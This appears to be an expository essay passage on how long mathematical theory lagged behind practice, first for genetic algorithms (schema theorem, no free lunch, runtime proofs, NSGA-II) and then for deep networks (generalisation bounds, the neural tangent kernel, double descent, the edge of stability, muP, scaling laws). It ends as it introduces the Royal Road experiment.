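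Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, explained why the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. He derived it from an equation that George Price had published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. If $z$ is any property of an individual and $w$ its fitness, selection alone changes the population average of $z$ by

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(z, \frac{w}{\bar w}\right).$$

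Let $z$ be 1 for strings that match a schema and 0 for the rest. The average of $z$ is then the schema's share of the population, and the equation multiplies that share by $f(H)/\bar f$, as Holland's theorem does before subtracting losses from crossover and mutation. But $z$ could also mark strings with an odd number of ones, or strings chosen at random. With a suitable term for the losses, the theorem holds for any such set, even when the algorithm searches no better than chance.

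Altenberg gives the example of a needle in a haystack. Suppose 101101 has fitness 100, the other 63 strings have fitness 1, and the population already contains a copy of 101101. Schemata such as 10\*\*\*\* then have above-average fitness because they include the needle, so they spread. But crossing the needle with other strings mostly produces strings of fitness 1, and the new members of these schemata are no more likely to have high fitness. To learn about the search, he lets $z$ mark strings whose fitness exceeds some threshold. The same equation then shows that a genetic algorithm can beat random search only if parents' fitness correlates with their chance of having exceptionally fit offspring. Whether it does depends on the problem and on how the user has coded it.

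Later work improved the mathematics but did not confirm the original explanation. In *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997) used an exact equation that includes the copies of a schema that crossover creates. They showed how fit schemata arise from smaller fit ones, but found no general preference for short schemata with few fixed positions. Where crossover rebuilds more schemata than it breaks, large ones tend to do better.

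White is more sympathetic to the field. He credits Riccardo Poli with theorems that answer the complaints about single generations and changing averages, and he thinks critics have often attacked a much stronger hypothesis, that the algorithm always converges to the class of strings with the best average. He also thinks the ordinary hypothesis is vague enough to be true on some readings. That is a weak defence, because nobody can test the hypothesis without first choosing a reading.

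### Exact models and convergence

The schema theorem follows one pattern at a time. A complete description has to follow every possible string, and this is manageable on paper if the population is infinite, because chance then averages out. If $x_i$ is the share of string $i$ in the population, its share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = \sum_{j,k} T(i \leftarrow j,k)\,\frac{w_j w_k}{\bar w^2}\,x_j x_k,$$

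where $T(i \leftarrow j,k)$ is the probability that parents $j$ and $k$ produce the child $i$. Michael Vose derived this for genetic algorithms in 1990, and again with Gunar Liepins in 1991. According to Altenberg, the biologist Montgomery Slatkin had used the same general form in 1970, three years after Bagley's hexapawn programs. The theory lag could therefore be 3 years or 23, depending on whether an equation counts before anybody in the field knows about it.

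In 1992, Nix and Vose published an exact model of genetic algorithms with finite populations. They treated the algorithm as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state is an entire population. Even ten strings of six bits can form about $6 \times 10^{11}$ different populations, and the table of transition probabilities needs an entry for every pair of them, which makes it too large to fill in for any problem worth solving.

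The model is still useful for proofs that don't need the numbers. In 1994 Rudolph, in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, used a Markov chain to prove that the standard genetic algorithm never converges to the best solution. Mutation can turn any population into any other, however unlikely the change. The chance that the population lacks the best string therefore settles at a positive value, and an algorithm that runs forever will find and lose that string infinitely often. For example, suppose all four strings in a population are optimal and have six bits, with a mutation rate of 0.01. Mutation damages a given copy about 6 per cent of the time and all four copies at once about once in 85,000 generations.

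Rudolph proved that the algorithm does converge if it stores the best string found so far, even if the stored copy takes no part in breeding. He regarded convergence as a minimal requirement and saw no practical value in knowing about it, since listing every string would also find the best one. Like De Jong, he pointed out that Holland had not designed the algorithm for optimisation, so the failure to converge is a stronger objection to engineers' use of it than to Holland's design.

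### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked whether any search method is better than the others across the board. They proved that it is not, if the comparison covers every possible problem with equal weight. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where $f$ runs over all possible problems on a finite set of candidates, $m$ is the number of different candidates tried, and $d$ is the list of values found.

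An example with three candidates shows why. Suppose each is worth either 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems, and the searcher may try two candidates. Her first choice is worth 1 in four of the problems. In the other four, her second choice is worth 1 in exactly two, whichever candidate she picks. Every strategy finds a candidate worth 1 in six of the eight problems, because across all possible problems the value of one candidate carries no information about the value of another.

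The theorems therefore rule out the claim that genetic algorithms beat random search on average over all problems. On that average, a method that always moves to worse neighbours does as well as one that climbs. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from a few test problems. Real problems have structure, but they argue that a user has to know what it is and choose an algorithm that exploits it. They add that the result holds for various uneven weightings of problems as well as for equal weighting.

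A genetic algorithm can still be very good at loading vans. Swapping one small parcel for another changes the fee by only a few euros, so similar loads usually have similar values, and a method that searches near good loads can exploit this. Most of the functions in the theorem's average have no such regularity. The theorem also counts only distinct candidates, so it doesn't cover differences in computing time or evaluations wasted on repeated strings. And it allows one algorithm to beat another by a lot on a few problems while losing by a little on many.

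### Counting the steps

Since 1997, a theorist who wants a positive result has had to specify the problem it applies to. In runtime analysis, the theorist chooses an algorithm and a family of problems, then bounds the expected number of fitness evaluations the algorithm needs to first find the best solution. *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* (2022) dates the foundations of the area to the 1990s, with scattered earlier results.

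The simplest case has one parent and one mutated child. The problem, OneMax, is to maximise the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits. Each bit of the child flips with probability $1/n$, and the child replaces the parent if it is at least as good. Suppose the parent has $i$ zeros left. One way to improve is to flip exactly one of those zeros and nothing else. For a particular zero, the chance of this is

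$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \ge \frac{1}{en},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. With $i$ zeros to choose from, the chance of an improvement is at least $i/(en)$, so the expected wait is at most $en/i$ evaluations. In the worst case the parent starts with nothing but zeros and gains a single one each time. Adding up the waits gives

$$en\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n\right) = e\,n\,H_n.$$

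For $n = 100$ this is about 1,410 evaluations, compared with roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings. Flipping the last zero accounts for up to 272 of them. A random starting string has about 50 ones, but this lowers the bound by less than 200, because the early improvements are quick.

Theorists moved on from OneMax, a toy problem with an obvious answer, to linear functions, in which each bit has its own weight. As Jägersküpper recounts in *A Mix of Markov-Chain and Drift Analysis*, Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved in 2002 that the expected time is again at most a constant times $n \log n$. Their proof was long and involved because a child can gain one high-weight bit and lose several low-weight ones, so its fitness can rise while its number of correct bits falls. For OneMax, Hwang and Witt (2019) report in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* that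 the expected time is known up to an error of order $(\log n)/n$, which tends to zero as the strings get longer.

The analysis also produced a design rule when Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that a mutation rate of $1/n$ is best on linear functions. For De Jong's strings of 24 to 240 bits, that rate would be roughly 4 to 40 times the 0.001 he recommended. The proof doesn't contradict his recommendation, because he ran populations with frequent crossover on different functions. Even on OneMax, crossover raises the best rate to about $1.618/n$.

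### A proof that crossover can help

Most of these results concern algorithms with no crossover. By the mid-1990s researchers still had not proved that crossover gave a substantial advantage on any family of problems. Its supporters had proposed the Royal Road functions as an example, but a simple hill climber did better on them than a genetic algorithm.

In *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jansen and Wegener (1998) presented a family of functions called Jump. As in OneMax, fitness rises with the number of ones, but only up to $n - m$ ones. It then drops sharply, and is highest when all the bits are ones. A search by mutation quickly reaches $n - m$ ones and gets stuck there, since it has to flip the last $m$ zeros all at once. With $n = 100$ and $m = 4$, the chance of doing this is about 1 in 262 million per attempt.

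Crossover can get over the ditch if the parents have their zeros in different places. Two such parents with 96 ones each differ at eight positions. Jansen and Wegener used uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so the child gets a one at all eight positions with probability $1/2^8$, or 1 in 256. The mutation that follows must also leave the child unchanged, which lowers the chance of success to about 1 in 700.

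Most of the proof shows that such parents exist. A population at the edge of the ditch might consist of near-copies with their zeros in the same places, and crossing them would achieve nothing. Jansen and Wegener used a population of $n$ strings and divided the run into phases. They showed that all the strings soon reach the edge, and that mutation then spreads the zeros out until no position has too many. From then on, a random pair has at least an even chance of sharing no zeros. For any fixed $m$, the genetic algorithm needs on the order of $n^2 \log n$ evaluations, while algorithms without crossover need on the order of $n^m$. If $m$ grows like $\log n$, only the algorithm with crossover runs in polynomial time.

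The proof required an unusual algorithm. To keep crossover from disturbing the spread of the 0s, the algorithm uses it in only one step out of $n \log n$, or about one in 460 for 100 bits, whereas De Jong had used a crossover rate of about 0.6. Jansen and Wegener had also designed the function so that crossover would help. Still, the result was a real guarantee about a genetic algorithm, with a theory lag of 31 years from Bagley's programs. It also explains how crossover helps, though the explanation differs from Holland's. The parents contribute 1s scattered anywhere along the string rather than compact blocks of neighbouring bits, and the benefit depends on the population staying diverse.

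### NSGA-II: twenty years from algorithm to proof

NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) is easier to date than genetic algorithms in general because its designers published it as a complete, working method in 2002. It handles problems with several conflicting goals, such as earning high fees while carrying little weight. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2021) calls it the most intensively used algorithm of its kind in real-world applications and gives the first mathematical analysis of its running time. That analysis appeared at a conference in 2022, 20 years after the algorithm was published.

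A problem with several goals usually has no single best solution. One load dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. In the parcel example, 110000 earns 13 euros and weighs 7 kilograms, so it dominates 011010, which weighs the same but earns 12. The load 111010 earns 18 euros but weighs 10 kilograms, so neither it nor 110000 dominates the other. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front, and the user wants to see a good selection of them. In each generation, NSGA-II pools parents and children, ranks them by dominance and keeps the better half. It breaks ties by crowding distance, which measures how far a solution is from its neighbours with the same rank.

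Zheng and Doerr tested this on OneMinMax, where the two goals are to maximise the number of ones and the number of zeros in a bit string. Every string is on the Pareto front, and the task is to find all $n+1$ trade-offs. They proved that a population at least four times the size of the front never loses a trade-off it has found, and covers the whole front in an expected number of generations of order $n \log n$. For 100 bits, that means a front of 101 points and a population of 404. A population only as large as the front will almost certainly keep missing a constant fraction of the points for an exponentially long time. In their experiments about 20 per cent were missing, although the points found were evenly spread and might satisfy a user.

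Points go missing because NSGA-II calculates crowding distances only once per generation, in the selection step. Two neighbouring solutions can each have a small crowding distance because the other is there, and the algorithm may then delete both. Recalculating the distances after every deletion greatly reduces the problem. Other researchers had tested this change experimentally in 2006, but it was analysed mathematically only after the first proof, so a user who read the experimental papers could have adopted it 16 years earlier.

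Theorists analysed a simpler multi-objective algorithm, SEMO, as early as 2002, the year NSGA-II came out. SEMO makes one child at a time and keeps every solution that no other dominates, which can make its population impractically large. The first proof for NSGA-II left out crossover, which genetic algorithms normally use. A 2022 proof included crossover but did not show that it sped up the algorithm. Proofs of a speed-up came in 2023.

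The mathematics was probably not the only obstacle. Zheng and Doerr emphasise that the algorithm could be analysed in much the same way as simpler related ones. The topic had gone 20 years without a result, yet within about two years other papers had covered noisy problems, a network design problem and several variants. Some of the delay may be due to how few people worked on it, since *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* describes the area as small and says that progress on multi-objective algorithms was slower than on single-objective ones.

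The most useful result for practitioners may be a negative one. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) proves that with three or more objectives, the algorithm can't find the full Pareto front of the OneMinMax benchmark in polynomial time, and has trouble even approximating it. A later proof showed that its successor, NSGA-III, avoids the problem with three objectives. Practitioners can use this as a design rule without understanding the proof, at least as a reason to try NSGA-III first.

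### What practitioners have now

Theorists were still working on Jump in 2025, when Opris, Lengler and Sudholt objected in *Achieving Tight Runtime Bounds on Jumpk* that the original proof applied only under unrealistic settings. An earlier version, *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024), proves that the population becomes almost as diverse as it can be, and that crossing the ditch then takes time of order $4^k$, where $k$ is the width of the ditch. For $k = 4$ that is 256, the same number as in the two-parent calculation above. Crossover's proven advantage on this function therefore no longer depends on using it very rarely, but this proof came 27 years after the first.

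In 2026, someone choosing which of 100 parcels to load into a van can use these results as a guide. She should store the best load found so far, start with a mutation rate of about 1 in 100, and keep the population from filling up with near-copies. If she also wants to minimise weight, she should make the population several times larger than the number of trade-offs she hopes to see. These rules are sensible defaults, but the theorems behind them were proved for a simpler case and don't strictly cover her problem, because the weight limit makes it harder than a linear function.

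She still can't find out in advance how long the run will take. The very exact predictions are for OneMax, which nobody needs to solve, and the convergence guarantee helps her as little as the one for Shuffle helped the dispatchers. For multi-objective problems with continuous variables, *An Experimental Approach for Running-Time Estimation of Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) estimates running times by experiment. Theorists can explain exactly why crossover helps on Jump, but people mostly test whether it helps on her parcels, or in the large evolutionary systems that now search for computer programs, by switching it off.

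## What theory explains about deep networks, and when it arrived

Rosenblatt's perceptron had a training guarantee within a few years, and the proof is short. Label each training example $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and write $x$ for its list of inputs. The perceptron starts with all its weights $w$ at zero and answers with the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. Whenever it gets an example wrong, the training rule adds $yx$ to the weights. Suppose that no input is longer than $R$, and that some set of weights $u$ of length 1 gets every example right with a margin, so that $y\,(u \cdot x) \ge \gamma$. Each correction then raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$. But the rule makes corrections only after mistakes, when $w$ and $yx$ don't point the same way, so each correction adds at most $R^2$ to the squared length of $w$. After $k$ corrections, $u \cdot w$ is at least $k\gamma$ and the length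 of $w$ is at most $R\sqrt{k}$. Since $u \cdot w$ can't exceed the length of $w$,

$$k \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

With inputs of length 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections, regardless of the number of weights. Albert Novikoff published a proof of this kind of bound in 1962.

In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely if the layer is wide enough. Their proofs used smoother units, but the idea is easier to see with units that replace negative values with zero. Ten such units can produce ten connected line segments that stay within 0.0025 of the curve $x^2$ between 0 and 1. The units switch on at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.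 The first has an output weight of 0.1, and the other nine have output weights of 0.2.

Anyone who knows the curve can write these weights down without training the network. The theorem doesn't cover a network that has to learn the curve from examples. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find good weights, or that weights which fit the examples will also fit the curve between them. It also can't explain why networks outperform other methods, because methods that never adapt their features can be universal approximators too (Wilson, 2025, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*).

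### Counting weights

Statisticians already had a theory of generalisation by then. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published bounds based on what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can split three points into two groups in every way, but they can't do this for any four points. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

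$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of training examples. For a classifier with a single layer, $d$ is roughly the number of weights. With 100 weights and a million examples, the last term is 0.01, which is a useful guarantee.

The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. If $d$ is the number of weights, the last term is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would still hold if the network got every new image wrong. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take 6 billion images. Using the number of weights for $d$ probably understates the term, because the VC dimension of a deep network is usually larger than its number of weights.

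Better constants would not fix this, because the VC dimension measures what a family of networks could fit, regardless of what they actually learn, and large networks can fit even random labels. Wilson makes the same objection to Rademacher complexity, a later measure based on how well a family fits random labels. He also notes that some statisticians had stopped worrying about the number of parameters long before 2012. In 1995 David MacKay wrote that Bayesians commonly fit models with more parameters than data points.

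### Counting bits

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, because a suitable one had existed for decades. It starts by giving each possible trained network $h$ a weight $P(h)$, chosen before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For error rates, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

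A natural choice of $P$ gives higher probability to networks with short descriptions. If a network fits into a file of $C$ bits, then $\log(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C \log 2$, plus a small correction. Storing each of the 60 million weights in 32 bits makes the last term about 24, which is worse than before. But if the trained network can be compressed to 100,000 bits without making its answers worse, the term drops to 0.17, even though the number of weights is the same.

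In 2022, researchers used this approach on a network with millions of weights trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They proved, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate was at most 16.6 per cent. Guessing would give 90 per cent, so the bound is informative, though good networks make far fewer mistakes than it allows. The basic theorem goes back to about 1984, and a refinement called PAC-Bayes to the 1990s. According to Wilson, the first informative bounds of this kind for neural networks came in 2017, and later ones covered language models with billions of weights. He suspects that most researchers didn't know the theory well.

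He also shows that a large model doesn't have to be a neural network to fit noise and still generalise. He uses a polynomial that includes powers of $x$ up to 150, with a penalty that rises steeply with the power. When the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, but the polynomial can still fit pure noise by using its high powers. It can represent almost anything, while the penalty favours simple fits where they work, and he thinks neural networks behave in much the same way.

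This removes a supposed contradiction between deep learning and statistics. It explains why a network that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but not why training produces such networks. Wilson offers a partial answer. As a network gets larger, flat regions, where the weights can change without much effect on the loss, take up a growing share of the possible settings. Training is therefore more likely to end in one, where the weights take fewer bits to store because they don't need to be precise. He still regards it as an open question why larger models compress better. Simon and colleagues accept the general idea that networks favour simple functions, but want to know how the architecture, the data and the training process bring this about. The bound also depends on the finished network's file size, so it can't be used to predict before training which network will do well.

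### Networks of unlimited width

Four years after the ImageNet result, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) described many neural-network algorithms as understood "only at a heuristic level". A much more detailed theory arrived in 2018, based on how networks behave as their layers become very wide.

Suppose a network has $n$ units in its middle layer, and its output is the sum of their signals divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Before training, the signals are random and mostly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt{n}$ and the output is about 1. If training shifts every signal by $\varepsilon$ in the useful direction, the shifts add up and the output moves by $n\varepsilon/\sqrt{n} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Moving the output by 1 therefore takes a shift of only 0.01 per signal in a network with 10,000 units, and 0.001 in one with a million. At infinite width, the network can learn its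 task while its middle units stay practically unchanged.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out the consequences. Because the weights hardly move from their starting values $\theta_0$, the network's output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Training therefore becomes a kind of linear regression, which mathematicians can solve. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel,

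$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0),$$

which measures how much a training step on example $x'$ changes the output for $x$. With squared error and small steps, the kernel determines the final output for any new input. This covers networks of any depth, from their random start to the end of training.

In this theory the middle layers learn nothing, so it cannot account for the way units in real image networks come to respond to edges, textures and shapes. Simon and colleagues report that it also often overestimates how many examples a network needs. *Position* uses it as a model of how to test an idealised theory. If the theory carries over to real networks, they should follow the linear approximation early in training and depart from it as their features change, and wider networks should follow it more closely. Experiments on image networks in 2019 found the early agreement.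 There is also recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) comes close to the linear case.

Dividing the output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ gives a different limit. Shifting every signal by $\varepsilon$ now moves the output by only $\varepsilon$, so the signals have to change substantially at any width. Theorists call this the rich regime and the $\sqrt{n}$ limit the lazy regime. They described the rich regime for shallow networks in 2018 and extended the description to deep ones in 2020 and 2021. The rich regime is closer to real training but much harder to solve.

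### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its error on new examples first falls, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In large networks, the error often falls again, a pattern called double descent. It peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. Textbooks used to describe only the first fall and the rise.

A linear model with two weights and two training examples shows what goes wrong at the peak. The first example has features 1 and 1 and the answer 1. The second has features 1 and 1.01 and the answer 1.1. The only weights that fit both are −9 and 10. Given a new example with features 1.1 and 1, the model predicts 0.1, although both training examples have similar features and answers of about 1. Now add a third feature, which is 0 for the first example and 0.5 for the second. Many sets of weights fit, including 0.5, 0.5 and 0.19. Gradient descent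 starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is very close to this one. The larger model's predictions are therefore less extreme.

Papers from 2019 and 2020 made double descent, in which error falls a second time as models grow, famous as a puzzle of modern deep learning. Wilson traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, and reproduces it in a deep image network and in a linear model. The theory lag could therefore be 3 years if counted from the 2019 papers, or 33 if counted from the 1989 work. Researchers had a correct account of simple cases for three decades, but few seem to have connected it with neural networks until those networks were large enough for the second fall in error to matter.

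### The edge of stability

Gradient descent has a speed limit. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. One step changes $w$ to

$$w - \eta a w = (1 - \eta a)\,w,$$

which brings $w$ closer to zero only if $a < 2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9, so it jumps from side to side and settles down. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps $w$ is more than 100 times as large as at the start. The one-weight network from the beginning, with its input of 2, has a curvature of 8, so it would diverge at any learning rate above 0.25.

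This suggests that builders should choose a learning rate well below the limit set by the curvature. But in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when each step uses the whole training set, the curvature in the steepest direction rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. With a learning rate of 0.01 it climbs to about 200, and the loss keeps falling overall, even though the weights could diverge at that curvature if the loss were quadratic.

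Alex Damian and colleagues published an explanation in 2022. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights change. Suppose training can also adjust $a$ in the simple loss above. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac12 w^2$, so large swings in $w$ push $a$ down. Once $a$ is below the limit, the swings die away, and whatever was raising the curvature can raise it again. Damian and colleagues derived a general version of this feedback. According to Simon and colleagues, later work closely predicts the path of the weights for several training methods by averaging out the swings and adding a penalty for curvature.

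This is a good example of theory that makes definite numerical claims about real networks, but it is incomplete. The theory is less developed for training on small random batches of examples, which is how most builders train. Theorists have proved that curvature rises in some networks without nonlinear functions, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for why it rises in ordinary ones.

### A rule for wider networks

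The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a rule for carrying settings from a small network to a wide one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it in 2021 by working out how the starting weights and learning rates must depend on width for every layer to keep learning at infinite width. For the middle layers, when training with the Adam method, the learning rate must be inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 is best at a width of 256, a network 32 times as wide, with a width of 8,192, needs 0.000125. The last layer must also start with smaller weights, which is the division by $n$ from the rich regime.

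*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the rule. With ordinary settings, the best learning rate for a small image classifier changed by roughly a factor of ten as its width went from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was still the best at 8,192. For language models, settings tuned on a model with 13 million weights were used to train one the size of BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result beat the published BERT-large, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a model with 40 million weights likewise beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and the tuning took 7 per cent of the compute needed to train it. The published models' own settings may have been far from the best.

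Practitioners adopted the rule quickly. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use versions of it, and mentions that Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP. Here theory preceded practice, since the rule came from an analysis of infinitely wide networks. The analysis gave a reason to expect the best learning rate to stabilize as width grows, but didn't prove that it would.

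In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) gave the first proof of this transfer, for networks without nonlinear functions. After one training step, the output of such a network is a polynomial in the learning rate. As the network gets wider, all the terms above the first power vanish, so the loss becomes a quadratic whose minimum settles at a fixed learning rate. The gap between the best learning rate and its limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width, so quadrupling the width halves the gap. Hayou extends the result to any fixed number of steps and shows that with ordinary settings the best rate drifts towards zero instead. He also cites mixed results from applying μP to language models and image generators.

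Kosson and colleagues may have found one reason for the mixed results. The rule assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs better than its existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In a network 16 times as wide, that factor should be four times as large. When they trained LLaMA-type language models, the factor quickly fell to about 1 at every width they measured, so for most of training the rule was correcting for a difference that no longer existed.

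The rule still worked in their experiments because of weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all the weights slightly at every step. Eventually, the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. In a network 16 times as wide, μP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative updates end up a quarter of the size, and the best learning rate transfers poorly. If the builder multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, the two changes cancel and the learning rate transfers well. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay as a setting that its method does not transfer. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a warm-up, which keeps the first steps small, and that builders can largely replace it with a longer explicit warm-up. If they are right, μP is a useful design rule,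 but its original explanation holds only early in training.

### Scaling laws

The most widely used numerical results about large networks didn't come from theory at all. Studies in 2017 and 2020 found that, within one family of architectures, the loss on new data falls in a regular way with the computing power used in training, the amount of data and the size of the network. The pattern is a power law. If $N$ is the size of the network, the part of the loss that greater size can remove is proportional to

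$$N^{-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a network ten times as large removes about 21 per cent of that part, and halving that part requires a network about 1,000 times as large.

The shape of the curve is easy to explain under the right assumptions about the data. One such assumption is that a task consists of many separate skills, and that the $k$-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A network with room for only the $N$ most common skills gets the rest wrong, and the frequencies of the missing skills add up to a total proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which is a power law. But the assumed frequencies determine the exponent, and there is no agreed way to measure these skills in ordinary text.

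Simon and colleagues list several rival explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data really vary and the way networks pack many features into few units. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the training method. Calculating them in advance from the data and the design would settle much of the question, but no current theory can do this reliably in realistic cases. Researchers can therefore use scaling laws to make predictions, but they still have no accepted explanation for them.

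### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues use most of these results to argue for a future theory they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence: models simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple laws found by measurement, theories of how to choose settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

The main solvable models of deep networks are networks without nonlinear functions and the linearised networks of the lazy regime. In the simplest network without nonlinear functions, the input is multiplied by two equal weights. If their product is $a$ and the correct value is $s$, then with very small training steps $a$ changes at the rate $2a(s-a)$. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. A component of the task that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Andrew Saxe and colleagues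 solved a much more general case in 2014. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

The evidence that networks behave alike is less settled. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Different networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, but recent work found that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

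The paper is frank about how little of this reaches practice. It concedes that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". It also answers several objections:

- Some sceptics say that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now. The reply is that deep learning's success is recent, that large models have revealed new regularities to explain, and that many more people now work on the problem.
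- Others say that the systems theorists understand are too primitive to tell us much about large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that those models will take a long time to understand, but argue that partial theories, such as rules for scaling settings, are already useful.
- A third complaint is that the structure of the data matters more than the learning process. They think the field needs a theory of both.
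- AI systems may also work out the theory before people do. They expect people to stay involved in the work, and see a theory that people can understand as useful for overseeing AI.

Critics of the paper say that learning mechanics has mainly explained what experimenters had already found. They accept the rules for scaling settings as an exception, but argue that people could have found such rules by experiment or with a toy model. They also report that engineers who train large language models get little use from the theory. In their view, even a successful theory would describe averages over the whole network, such as loss and curvature, and would not identify the procedure a particular model has learned for answering questions. *Position* argues more broadly that theorems about idealised limits rarely lead to observable predictions about real models.

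That complaint is too sweeping for the edge of stability and μP, because both theories made claims specific enough for experimenters to check on real networks. Kosson and colleagues, for example, found that part of the reasoning behind μP was wrong. The complaint is more justified for language models, the systems that people most want to understand. The paper's own list of open problems includes basic questions about them, such as what a feature is, why Adam trains them better than simpler methods do, and what determines the exponents of scaling laws.

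Wilson is more optimistic about generalisation, but he has his own list of properties that set neural networks apart. One is that they learn which inputs count as similar, so two photographs of faces turned at the same angle end up close together even if their pixels differ. Another is that separate training runs usually end at points joined by a path along which the loss stays close to zero, although people expected them to end in isolated solutions. A third is that language models can pick up a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights.

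The table measures lags from the 1986 demonstrations, except for the perceptron's, which it measures from the late 1950s. This makes some theories look slower than they were. Nobody clearly described the edge of stability until 2021, for instance, and an explanation followed about a year later.

| Result | Kind of theory | Date | Theory lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron training rule succeeds on separable examples | Guarantee | 1962 | about 4 years |
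| VC bounds on generalisation | Guarantee, but uninformative for large networks | 1971 | −15 years |
| Universal approximation | Guarantee that good weights exist | 1989 | 3 years |
| Double descent in simple models | Explanation | 1989, rediscovered in 2019 | 3 or 33 years |
| Order of learning in deep linear networks | Explanation | 2014 | 28 years |
| Informative generalisation bound for a neural network | Guarantee | 2017, from a theorem of about 1984 | 31 years |
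| Scaling laws | Prediction | 2017 | 31 years |
| Neural tangent kernel | Guarantee at infinite width | 2018 | 32 years |
| μP | Design rule | 2021 | 35 years |
| Edge of stability | Explanation for full-batch training | 2022 | 36 years |
| Learning-rate transfer in linear networks | Guarantee | 2025 | 39 years |
| Why scaling laws have the exponents they do | Explanation | none by 2026 | at least 40 years |

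## Experiments that tested the accepted explanations

Some of the best-known explanations in both fields went without a serious test for years. According to *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm*, some researchers cited the success of genetic algorithms as evidence for the building block hypothesis. But a method's success can't favour one explanation over others that also predict it. A useful experiment needs a case where the explanation and its rivals predict different results.

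### The Royal Road

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, built a problem on which the building block hypothesis should hold. The problem uses a 64-bit string divided into eight blocks of eight bits. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are ones and nothing otherwise. Each finished quarter of the string earns a bonus of 16 points, each finished half earns 32, and the whole string earns 64, so the best score is 256. Crossover should be able to join finished blocks into quarters, quarters into halves, and halves into the solution.

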